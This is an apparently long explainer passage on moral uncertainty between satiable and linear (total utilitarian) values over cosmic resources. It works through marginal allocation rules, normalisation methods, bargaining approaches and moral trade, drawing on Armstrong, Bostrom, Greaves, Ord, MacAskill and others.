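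With equal credences, the marginal rule achieves an expected value of almost exactly 1, much better than simpler rules. Giving everything to one hypothesis achieves 0.5. Dividing the stars in proportion to credence achieves 0.75, because half the stars fully satisfy the satiable hypothesis but give the linear one only half its maximum value.

The size of the satiable share depends heavily on the formula. R/(R + k) approaches its ceiling slowly, so extra resources always add a little value. On the curve 1 − 2^(−R), where R is the number of stars, each extra star halves the remaining shortfall. At p = 0.5, the satiable hypothesis gets 100 billion stars under the first formula and about 73 under the second, both tiny fractions of the total.

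### When a mixture goes to an extreme

When two hypotheses are both linear, the one with the larger slope after weighting by credence gets all the resources instead of a share, as with Clara's taste for galaxies and her altruism. If both are scaled to a maximum value of 1, a hypothesis with 50.1% credence gets everything.

"Goodharting" means pursuing an imperfect measure of what one wants so hard that the measure stops being a good guide. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Stuart Armstrong asks whether this is a mistake. In his example, a robot stands between two squares. It earns a reward of 1 for each turn it spends on the correct square, but it can never find out which one that is. It gives the left square a 50.1% chance of being correct, so its best policy is to go left and stay there.

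Although this seems unfair to the right square, Armstrong concludes that the extreme policy is optimal even for someone who cares only about that square. This holds if they have to approve a policy before learning which square the odds will favour, and each square is equally likely to be favoured. An even chance of getting every turn is then better for them than having the robot alternate, because alternating wastes turns in the middle.

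The robot's best policy changes if returns diminish. In Armstrong's example, the reward for another turn on a square falls to 1/(1 + ln n) after n turns there. The reward falls very slowly, and the total still has no upper limit. If the robot also gives slightly less weight to later turns, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares forever, whatever its credences.

Turns that continue forever can still be very rare. Ignoring travel time and the discount on later turns, credences of 50.1% and 49.9% would divide the first million turns about 51 to 49. With credences of 90% and 10%, the right square would get about two of the first million turns. Slowly diminishing returns divide turns evenly only when the hypotheses are about equally likely. The solar-system group's curve gives unlikely hypotheses a much larger share, because its slope falls with the square of the resources already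 spent.

Armstrong thinks people fear extreme outcomes partly because they sense that their values are not linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun doesn't seem as good as one with both. An agent that mixes hypotheses about values therefore needs to represent diminishing returns explicitly. It also needs to include the right values among its hypotheses, avoid penalizing them for complexity, and put all the hypotheses on comparable scales.

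One reader of the post objected that the exact shape of the diminishing returns might be hard to infer, and that shapes with slowly diminishing returns would dominate an average over the possible shapes. The reply was to rescale the possible shapes to prevent this. Rescaling helps, but uncertainty about the shape still has a large effect.

### An uncertain saturation point

Nobody knows whether a satiable value needs one star or a million to be satisfied. Owen Cotton-Barratt analysed a similar uncertainty in an essay about research problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, whose difficulty is unknown even to within a factor of ten. In his model, a problem is solved once the resources spent on it reach some threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within each power of ten over some range, every doubling of resources within that range adds the same chance of success.

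The same reasoning works for saturation points. Suppose that k lies between a and b and is spread evenly over the powers of ten in between. The expected value of R/(R + k) is then

(1/ln(b/a)) × ∫ R/(R + k) × dk/k, with k running from a to b.

This integral has an exact solution:

ln[b(R + a)/(a(R + b))]/ln(b/a).

When R is far from both ends of the range, this is close to ln(R/a)/ln(b/a), so expected value rises with the logarithm of resources. The value is almost fully satisfied if its saturation point is far below R, and hardly satisfied at all if it is far above R. Expected value is therefore roughly the fraction of the powers of ten between a and b that lie below R.

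For example, suppose k ranges from one star to all 10²² stars. Each tenfold increase in resources then adds about 1/22 (4.5%) of the maximum, and one galaxy provides about 53% of it. With equal credence in this uncertain hypothesis and in a linear one, the marginal rule gives about 2% of all resources to the uncertain hypothesis and 98% to the linear one. That 2% is 400 million galaxies, or about two billion times as many stars as the hypothesis got when k was known to be one star.

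Credence also matters more when k is unknown. When k was known, the satiable share grew only with the square root of the odds. With k unknown, it grows almost in proportion to the odds while the share is small. At 99% credence, practically all the resources go to the satiable hypothesis, so someone nearly certain that value has a ceiling, but with no idea where it is, has little reason to give up galaxies.

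Cotton-Barratt warns that the even spread is only an approximation and may break down when there are known limits. The upper limit matters most here. If k can be at most a million stars, the satiable share at equal credence falls from 400 million galaxies to about 50 galaxies. Ruling out very high saturation points therefore frees far more resources than working out whether a low saturation point is one star or ten.

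### Proposals for sharing the universe

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a division of this kind. Bostrom imagines that an AI instructed to do whatever is morally right discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. The AI might then turn the accessible universe into hedonium, killing everyone. Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way as a reserve where humans and animals could flourish, and to devote some hundred billion other galaxies to pleasure. He argues that this would be nearly as great a good "in fractional terms" as converting everything.

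In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Haggstrom (2014) objects that the other galaxies are irrelevant because they are full of hedonium either way. The decision affects only the Milky Way, which might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings if it is kept as a reserve, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones if it is not. Choosing the reserve would then be many orders of magnitude worse than every other immoral act on Earth. Haggstrom compares the argument from fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

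For someone certain of hedonistic utilitarianism, which is separable, this objection is correct. Fractions matter only to someone who also gives weight to another view and measures each by how close it comes to its own best outcome. Bostrom concedes that preferring the reserve means not always putting morality first. (Haggstrom shares the preference, but doubts that it is consistent with caring a great deal about morality.)

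Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest a more generous split. They expect that digital minds could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can, and compare three policies:

- humans get everything;
- the digital minds get everything;
- the digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Suppose ordinary humans get 0.01% of all resources, about two million galaxies, and a total utilitarian gets the rest. The utilitarian loses only a ten-thousandth of the attainable value, while the humans might get over 90% of the value they would get from owning everything. Both do much better under this split than they would with an even chance of either side taking everything.

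Moral trade can also produce such a split. In a moral trade, each party accepts an exchange because it makes the world better by that party's own moral view. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to start recycling if Annie stops littering. At cosmic scale, people with common-sense values could take the Milky Way and total utilitarians could take every other accessible galaxy. Both groups would then have a nearly ideal future, perhaps even if one started as a much smaller minority.

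Unlike a single person dividing resources between hypotheses, two groups will trade only if each gets something it wants. If the solar-system group already owns half of all the stars, more stars are almost worthless to it, so the happy-lives group would have to offer something else. Forethought notes that groups may differ in how much they care about location, beautiful or habitable places, delay and risk. The happy-lives group could offer nearby stars for distant ones, or resources now for more resources later. It could also agree to treat animals or digital minds better in its own galaxies. Since the solar-system group barely needs the stars it would give up, even a small concession might be enough.

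A "stratified utopia" extends this idea to conflicting values within one person as well as between people. It would be arranged in shells around the Earth. The innermost shell would be much like our world without its atrocities, and outer shells would offer very long lives, virtual worlds and non-human minds. The most distant galaxies would go to whatever maximises the most abstract and demanding values.

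A simple bargaining example shows why both sides might agree. Suppose nearby resources matter 100 times as much as distant ones under everyday values, and the reverse is true under exotic values.

| Division | Everyday values | Exotic values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each gets half of everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Everyday values get what is near, exotic values what is far | 100 | 100 |
| The reverse | 1 | 1 |

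Each side could get at most 101. Starting from equal shares, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, selects the middle row. So does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Both sides' values are linear in this example, so the gain comes entirely from wanting different resources. Two sides with linear values could therefore share the universe well if one cared mainly about its own neighbourhood. But a total utilitarian and someone who wants as many works of art as possible couldn't gain in this way if every galaxy were equally useful to both.

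### When sharing resources is not enough

Bostrom and colleagues require that the satiable values face "no direct opposition" for epsilon-magnanimity to apply. This condition limits all of these proposals, because many disagreements are about something other than resources.

**Extinction risk** cannot be confined to one part of the universe. Suppose that settling other stars carries a 20% risk of a war that kills everyone, including those who stayed at home. With k at a tenth of a solar system, as before, the solar-system group already has 91% of its maximum, so it would refuse the risk. The happy-lives group would accept it eagerly.

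Deciding when to launch superintelligent AI is a similar case. In Bostrom's model of what is best for people now alive, waiting can make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. A total utilitarian would wait millions of years to reduce the risk by one percentage point. There can be only one launch date, and the total utilitarian can't compensate people who will die during the wait by offering them galaxies.

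Bostrom and colleagues add that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk. They argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. Fairness may be a good reason to give everyone something, but it doesn't settle how much risk to impose on her.

**Contested places** are a problem even when the values involved need few resources. Some people hope to see a third Jewish temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where Al-Aqsa Mosque stands, and many others would be devastated if the mosque were destroyed. Giving either side resources elsewhere, even a million empty galaxies, would not help. Such conflicts are most likely between satiable views tied to particular places, since a total utilitarian can usually accept another star instead.

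**Objections to what happens anywhere** are harder to avoid. Someone who thinks it wrong to create digital servants will object to them even in the most distant galaxy, and on views that value goods and bads separately, a tiny amount of suffering can ruin an outcome. Armstrong gives a version of the robot example in which one option is worth 1.5 on the more likely hypothesis and −0.1 on the other. At credences of 50.1% and 49.9%, that option has an expected value of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the harmless option of going left. The robot therefore chooses an option that is harmful according to the hypothesis it thinks slightly less likely.

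A collective decision can also block a division of resources that would otherwise have worked. Forethought warns that a majority might ban something that it cares little about but that a minority values enormously. Total utilitarians could own nearly every galaxy and still lose almost all the value they hoped for if the law forbade creating the minds they wanted to create.

**Threats** exploit differences in values. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob may wish that Alice had never existed, whether or not he complies. Forethought points out that people with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to those who are willing.

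If people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats, Forethought expects a mostly great future only on views that have an upper bound, assess goods and bads together, and don't give bads much extra weight. Preventing threats would make the other bounded views much easier to satisfy too.

Any division also has to last. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both flourish than to stop one side from later trampling the other. Humans with 0.01% of the resources would be badly outnumbered. One suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement, including when they design their successors. This raises the question of whether engineering their consent is acceptable.

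### Goods that linear views share

Linear views can sometimes gain from "hybrid goods", which serve two views at once. A hedonist and someone who values wisdom might agree on a society that is both blissful and wise. In another of Armstrong's examples, the robot can choose a square worth 0.7 on the left hypothesis and 0.5 on the right one, or a square with these values reversed. Splitting the time equally between these squares would give two equally powerful linear views 0.6 each, compared with 0.5 each from splitting it between the original squares.

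But two views that each start with half the resources can at most double their value, and only if a hybrid use of all the resources is almost perfect for both. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that is close to ideal for a hundred different views. Forethought adds that similar views may gain less than dissimilar ones. For example, two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other.

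Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a more promising kind of trade, in which people give up what only they want to create something they all value. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values both copies of themselves and flourishing civilisations linearly, but values the civilisations only a thousandth as much. Acting alone, each fills their own galaxy with copies and gets 1 unit of value. If they all create flourishing civilisations instead, each person gets a thousandth of a unit from every galaxy, or 1,000 units in all.

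A second example adds needs with diminishing returns. Ten billion people have $10,000 each. Each person values spending x dollars on basic needs at √x, each dollar spent on copies of themselves at 0.025, and each dollar anyone spends on the shared good at 5 × 10⁻¹².

| | Basic needs | Copies | Shared good | Value to that person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone acts alone | $400 | $9,600 | $0 | 260 |
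| Everyone contributes | $100 | $0 | $9,900 | 505 |
| One person keeps their money while the others contribute | $400 | $9,600 | $0 | 755 |

The marginal rule explains the first two rows. Acting alone, people spend on basic needs until the next dollar adds only 0.025, which happens at $400. If all ten billion people contribute together, each dollar a person gives brings ten billion dollars to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to that person. Copies are then no longer worth funding, and people stop spending on basic needs at $100.

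The last row shows the free-rider problem. Each person does best by keeping their money while everyone else pays, but if they all keep their money, they end up with 260 instead of 505. Forethought thinks governments that can tax people are the most reliable solution, and finds voluntary contracts surprisingly hard to make work. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, to avoid paying for it.

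Forethought also considers cooperation with distant civilisations that make decisions similarly. If my contributing is evidence that they will contribute too, I can't expect them to pay if I don't. This avoids free-riding without a government, but it relies on the same disputed decision theory as other forms of acausal trade.

In the second example, people value a dollar of copies five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, so funding the shared good together is worthwhile only if at least five billion of them take part. A dictator with all the money would spend $400 on basic needs and the rest on copies. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, as long as people can still coordinate.

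People who always give a fixed fraction of their wealth to shared goods, as many seem to today, would not give more if their contributions became far more effective. If returns to private spending diminish and people don't coordinate, spreading wealth across more people can reduce spending on shared goods, because a billion people have more private wants to satisfy than one very rich person does.

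People may also pool their resources to fund a good that only some of the population values. Forethought compares a good that all ten billion people value with a national project that only one billion of them value, but value 100 times as much. The billion nationalists get ten times as much value from funding their project together as they would from joining everyone else to fund the good that all ten billion value.

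## How much weight insatiable theories get under moral uncertainty

Anyone who weighs moral hypotheses by expected value has to compare a gain on one value scale with a loss on another, and the scales have no common unit. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, illustrate the difficulty with two small populations:

| | People | Average welfare | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
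| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 16 | 25 | 400 |

A is better by 25 on the average view, and B is better by 200 on the total view. For someone with equal credence in both views, which option is better overall depends on the normalisation, the rule that puts the two scales into common units. If the numbers are compared directly, B is better. But an averagist could just as well write 50 million and 25 million instead of 50 and 25, which would put A far ahead. This would change none of the average view's recommendations, because only the ratios between differences in value matter.

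### A second scaling for the two groups

The square-root rule in the previous section measured value under each hypothesis on a scale from 0 with no resources to 1 with all of them. As a result, a whole universe of happy lives counted for no more under the linear hypothesis than a few well-run solar systems did under the satiable one. It seems at least as natural to give the first resources the same value under each hypothesis, since villagers from both groups were equally keen to dig a second well.

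Keep the saturation point, k, at one star system, and let p be the credence in the satiable hypothesis.

1. Choose units so that the first resources add 1 per star on both scales. R stars are then worth R on the linear scale and kR/(R + k) on the satiable one, which never exceeds k.
2. If the satiable hypothesis has x stars, giving it slightly more adds pk²/(x + k)² per star and costs 1 − p.
3. The two are equal when x = k(√(p/(1 − p)) − 1).

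At p = 0.5, the satiable hypothesis gets nothing, compared with 100 billion stars on the first scaling. At p = 0.9 it gets two star systems, and at p = 0.999 it gets about 31. It would get a whole galaxy only if the odds in its favour were more than 10²³ to one.

There are many possibilities between these two scalings. Let s be the value of having all the resources on the linear scale, divided by the value of having them all on the satiable scale. The first scaling sets s at 1 and the second at 10²². At equal credences, the satiable hypothesis gets √(10²²/s) − 1 stars:

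| Relative stakes of the linear hypothesis (s) | Stars for the satiable hypothesis | Share of its maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 billion | Practically all |
| 10¹² | 100,000 | 99.999% |
| 10²⁰ | 9 | 90% |
| 10²¹ | 2.2 | 68% |
| 10²² | 0 | 0% |

So when people can divide the stars, the satiable hypothesis does well unless the scaling is close to the second extreme.

All-or-nothing choices are much more sensitive to the scaling. One example is the earlier choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. On the first scaling, a credence of just over 0.002% in the satiable hypothesis is enough to make the gamble worse. On the second, a credence of one in 10¹⁷ in the linear hypothesis is enough to make it better. Two people who are both 99% sure of the satiable hypothesis can therefore disagree about the gamble simply because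 they use different scalings.

### Three views and a choice

MacAskill and Moorhouse explore the problem using three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. The first has no bounds on value. The second has an upper and a lower bound. The third has the same upper bound as the second but no lower bound, so it is satiable in good things and insatiable in avoiding bad ones.

| View | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
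| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bounds | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

If we simply average each column, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.533. A guarantee of it is then as good as about a 53% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an arbitrary choice. They consider several alternatives:

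- **Range normalisation** makes the gap between the worst and best futures equal on every view. A related method uses the gap between the worst future and extinction.
- **Variance normalisation** makes the typical spread of value equal, measured by the standard deviation over a fixed prior distribution of outcomes.
- **Pairwise comparison** looks for something on which two views plausibly agree. The first and third views both count bad things without limit, so we can match them there. The second and third differ only in how they treat bad things, so we can match them on the value of reaching the upper bound. Together, the two matches also fix how the first view compares with the second.

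MacAskill and Moorhouse then compare a safe option with an ambitious one.

| | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the numbers above give the following expected values. Extinction has a value of zero in every row. Each row has its own units, so values can only be compared within a row.

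| Method | Safe option | Ambitious option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Equal gap from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Equal gap from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Variance, if the four outcomes are equally likely on the prior | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Variance, if the prior gives the best future 1% and the worst 0.01%, with the rest split equally | 0.81 | −0.83 |
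| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

Variance normalisation can favour either option, depending on the prior. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it only slightly favours the safe option under their own assumptions.

The −333 in the first row comes almost entirely from the third view, on which a 10% chance of dystopia costs 1,000 units. If that 10% were an extra chance of extinction instead, even this method would favour the ambitious option, by 0.70 to 0.53. So the safe option wins in that row because the third view is insatiable about suffering, and not because two of the three views are satiable in good things. (In separate draft work, MacAskill estimates that moral uncertainty should make us give bad things about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones.)

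Pairwise comparison favours the ambitious option because it multiplies the first view's scale by 10,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse find variance normalisation and pairwise comparison the most plausible methods of their kinds. They think both methods make the difference in value between extinction and the best future larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. However, they call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusion.

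### Equal say

The case for variance normalisation comes mainly from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They start from a principle of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions.

Range normalisation can violate this principle badly. In one example, Sophie gives 99% credence to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids lying and sorts nearly all acts into permissible and impermissible. Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Range normalisation makes the two theories' ranges equal, so a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as a drop from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom, a difference of about 20 billion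 lives. Even if her credence in the absolutist theory were one in 100 million, its objection to lying would carry as much weight as saving 200 lives, so range normalisation implies that Sophie should let her family die.

Variance normalisation reduces this effect because it takes account of all the options, not just the extremes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a geometric argument for it. With two options, each theory can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives them. A theory that is indifferent between the options lies on the diagonal and has no influence on the choice. The further a theory is from the diagonal, the more influence it has. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the values, so giving theories equal influence means giving them equal variance. The same holds for any finite number of options. The argument assumes that straight-line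 distance is the right measure, and one of the alternatives leads back to range normalisation.

For a linear hypothesis, the effect depends on how rare great futures are under the prior. Suppose the prior gives extinction a 50% chance, the best future a one-in-a-million chance, and the common-sense utopia the rest. On the linear scale, practically every outcome is close to zero, and the best future is 1,000 standard deviations above extinction. On the satiable scale, with k at one star, it is only about four standard deviations above. The difference between extinction and the best future therefore counts 250 times as much on the linear scale. That would decide many all-or-nothing choices in favour of the linear hypothesis, but if the stars can be divided, about six billion of them would still be allocated to the satiable hypothesis.

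Pairwise comparison also requires an arbitrary choice of the point at which the two theories match. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show this with the average and total views. If the two views match in worlds with one person, the total view determines almost every real decision about population, because adding people to a world of billions barely changes the average. If they match in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost everything. The two scalings of the solar-system example also differ in where they match the hypotheses, one at the first star and the other at the last.

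### What happens when the universe turns out larger

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject every method of comparing moral theories that uses the best or worst feasible future as a fixed point. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. A method based on the range between the best and worst futures would then have cut an unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been in any choice with stakes of a known size, which Forethought calls absurd.

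The objection is convincing for choices of fixed size. Suppose someone has equal credence in the two hypotheses and scores each from 0 to 1. A project would fill one more star with happy lives but lower the satiable score by 10⁻¹⁵. If there are 10¹³ stars, the project raises the linear score by 10⁻¹³ and is worthwhile. If there are 10²² stars, it raises the linear score by only 10⁻²² and isn't worthwhile, although it would create the same happy lives and lose the same satiable value. This is especially awkward for a linear theory because separability implies that a star's value doesn't depend on how many others exist.

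But range-based methods don't reduce the influence of linear theories on every choice. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 0.01 on the linear scale, however many stars there are. Critics can still object that the weight of this reduction should have risen a billionfold. When people with equal credence in the two hypotheses divide the stars, the linear hypothesis even gains from the discovery, because the satiable share falls from about three parts in 10 million to one part in 100 billion.

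A defender of statistical methods could reply that new evidence should never change the scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose fixing the scale with the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the credences they would have before any evidence. Learning that the universe is larger would then raise the stakes for a linear theory, as it should, without changing the scale.

A fundamental prior has to include universes far larger than ours. Suppose it gives equal chances to a civilisation that fills 10²² stars and one that fills 10³⁰. The standard deviation of value under a linear theory is then about 5 × 10²⁹ stars, so filling all 10²² stars in a universe like ours is worth only a fifty-millionth of a standard deviation. If the prior also includes infinite universes, the standard deviation may not be finite. A fixed prior solves the problem of changing weights, but it may leave linear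 theories with almost no influence in a universe like ours.

### Why large populations favour the total view

Greaves and Ord ask what happens if people maximise expected value across theories of population ethics. They compare the total view with the average view, variable-value views and two person-affecting views. They find that, for any fixed scaling between the theories and any credence in the total view above zero, the option the total view favours has the highest expected value once the population at stake is large enough. Greaves and Ord say the total view then "overpowers" its rivals.

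The simplest of the three cases is adding one person whose life is good but below average. On the total view, the gain is the same however many people already exist. On the average view, the loss shrinks toward zero as the existing population grows, and on person-affecting views nothing is lost. The total view therefore gains influence relative to the average view as the population grows. Variable-value theorists hoped for the opposite, which was to follow the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones.

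In the second case, everyone now alive can give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity avoids early extinction, it will last a million years, with seven billion people in each century.

- The sacrifice costs 0.1% of seven billion lives, or 7 million lives' worth of welfare.
- There would be 10,000 more centuries, with 70 trillion people in all. One part in 100,000 of that is 700 million lives.

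The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so the sacrifice is justified even if credence in the total view is only about 1% of credence in the person-affecting view. In the third case, people spend a century at 90% of their usual quality of life to settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years. Each planet has a tenth of Earth's population, with lives half as good. The ratio of gain to loss is then 100 million to one.

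These figures depend on matching the two theories pairwise, so that both give equal weight to a benefit to someone now alive. Greaves and Ord say that overpowering is much harder to get with a statistical method, and that it occurs only under some versions of that method.

There are also two exceptions within their framework. First, the stakes under critical-level views grow with population too. A 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level c have the same effect as 50% in a view with critical level c/5. This combined view may oppose creating the extra lives if they would be mediocre or the critical levels are high. Second, a theory can avoid being outweighed if its opposition to the larger population also grows without limit. Greaves and Ord doubt that any other plausible theory does this. But the procreation asymmetry, which they don't include in their comparison,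 seems to, because in its simplest version the losses from miserable lives have no limit. More planets then raise the stakes on both sides, and the outcome depends on the credences and the scaling.

Many people will see this result as fanaticism again. Someone can adopt a ceiling on value to avoid risking a very good world for a tiny chance of a vast one. But if they maximise expected value across theories, and scale the theories to agree on the value of the first star, even a one-in-a-trillion credence that value is linear makes them take the 0.001% gamble. The ceiling would prevent this only if they were practically certain of it.

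Greaves and Ord sympathize somewhat with people who regard this as a reason to reject the expected-value approach. They point out that the approach leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, except that lives in the huge population are barely above the combined critical level. They find this somewhat more plausible than the original conclusion, because the population with excellent lives is only modestly better on most rival theories, while the huge one is vastly better on the total view. They also note that people regularly act on unlikely possibilities when the stakes are high, for example by locking a bicycle even if the chance of theft on a given day is below 5%.

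The same problem arises for theories that don't concern large populations. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of their credence to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories value lives equally, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions. So rejecting linear theories would not be enough to avoid fanaticism.

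### Limiting influence by credence

Some philosophers avoid comparing stakes across theories. The simplest method is to follow the theory with the highest credence, but this can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose theory A has 51% credence this month, and following it gains 1 unit by A's standards and loses 10 by B's. Next month, new arguments raise B to 51%, and following B gains 1 unit by B's standards and loses 10 by A's. Someone who follows the leading theory each time ends up 9 units worse off by both standards than if they had done the opposite. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that problems of this kind affect other methods that avoid comparing value across theories, including variance normalisation.

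Theories that could trade would avoid this loss. In the moral parliament proposed by Bostrom and Ord, each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, who bargain and then vote. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes an extra trick in which the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes always wins. This gives even a majority that could win every vote a reason to bargain. One linear delegate among a hundred could never force the parliament to gamble away a utopia, but could give up influence over other issues in exchange for more influence over those that affect distant galaxies.

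Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the bargaining part of this idea precise. They use a version of the Nash bargaining solution that allows for unequal credences. It selects the option that maximises

(gain under theory 1)^p × (gain under theory 2)^(1 − p),

where p is the credence in theory 1 and each gain is relative to a "disagreement point", the outcome if bargaining fails. Multiplying one theory's scale by a million multiplies every product by the same constant, so the choice stays the same. No common unit is necessary.

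Suppose each of the two groups gets nothing if bargaining fails. At equal credences, the bargaining solution then gives the satiable hypothesis about 100 billion stars, the same as when both hypotheses are scored from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that failure gives everything to one hypothesis, chosen with probability equal to its credence. The result at equal credences is the same, but with 99.9% credence in the satiable hypothesis, it gets about 100 trillion stars instead of 3 trillion. That is still only about 200 of the 20 billion galaxies.

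The bargaining solution differs most clearly from maximising expected value when there are only two options and each theory favours a different one. If the disagreement point gives each theory the value of its less preferred option, the solution is a lottery that picks each theory's preferred option with probability equal to the credence in that theory. With 99% credence in the satiable theory and 1% in the linear one, the lottery picks the linear theory's option 1% of the time, however many galaxies are at stake.

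Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a third option, C, which gives each theory 70% of the value it would get from its favourite option. At credences between 30% and 70%, bargaining selects C, and so does maximizing expected value if both theories are scored from 0 to 1. At 80% credence in one theory, maximizing expected value always selects that theory's favourite, while bargaining selects it with probability one third and C otherwise.

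There is no obvious fact about what would happen if imaginary negotiations failed, so the disagreement point may be as arbitrary as a choice of units. The abstract of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* calls the method "somewhat less prone" to fanaticism than expected value. Even so, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer at least one version of expected value.

Another approach treats credence as a kind of property right, so that a person with x% credence in a theory should use x% of their resources as it recommends. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant call this principle Proportionality in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Someone torn between funding deworming pills abroad and soup kitchens at home would split their donations. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions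 of dollars, appear to follow a similar principle.

Dividing resources in proportion to credence protects minority theories, but it doesn't account for how much each theory gains from its share. A satiable theory with 1% credence would get 200 million galaxies, even though very few would be enough to satisfy it.

Kaczmarek and colleagues raise two further problems. Many choices are indivisible, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. And following each theory separately can be disastrous. In one of their examples, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Partly blocking both kills all the animals, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Under either theory, blocking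 neither shaft achieves 90% of the value of the best option, but Proportionality recommends partly blocking both.

They therefore propose that representatives of the theories bargain with each other. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which each representative first receives resources in proportion to credence. At equal credences, the two groups' representatives would each start with half the stars and could then make the kind of moral trade described earlier. The linear hypothesis's representative would end up with almost everything it values, but through trade and not because the hypothesis's stakes outweighed everything else.

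### Should linear delegates have given up this universe?

Once representatives can trade, a linear theory might end up with much less influence. Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, imagines Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. They think it equally likely that the universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ computations or a number too large to write out in digits. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large. Tom is happy to accept because any extra influence over the large universe is worth far more to him than everything he could do in the small one.

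Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same deal. Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain 10²² or 10³⁰ usable stars, and linear and satiable delegates each start with half the influence. If the linear delegates give up all their influence in the small universe, they lose 2.5 × 10²¹ stars in expectation. If they get an extra millionth of the large universe in return, they gain 5 × 10²³ stars in expectation, 200 times as much.

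We seem to live in the small universe, according to our best current cosmology. If such a deal binds us, delegates who care little about astronomical numbers of lives should now control the parliament. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this as a way to resist their own conclusion that more is at stake on unbounded views, and cite a similar argument by the blogger Larks.

The obvious objection to Dai's argument is that nobody actually made the deal. His argument relies on updateless decision theory, under which people should follow the policy that would have looked best before they learned what they now know. Dai admits that this theory may be wrong and that nobody knows exactly what it implies for humans. In the later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he accepts that a total utilitarian may not be persuaded. The argument also depends on when we imagine the deal being made. Before anyone knew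 any physics, vastly larger universes may have seemed likely enough to make the deal very attractive. If we imagine it being made last week, it depends only on whatever uncertainty remained then.

Commenters on Dai's original post raised other difficulties:

- A parliament that decides one issue at a time can't make trades across time. One that settles everything at once needs rules for what happens when people learn more about ethics and change their credences.
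- Human nature may prevent one side from keeping its promise. People who tried to devote far more of their lives to the distant future might become less productive, so the linear delegates might never receive their extra influence in the large universe.
- The universe may be infinite after all. The bet would then not have gone against the linear delegates, unless what matters is the finite part that we can reach.

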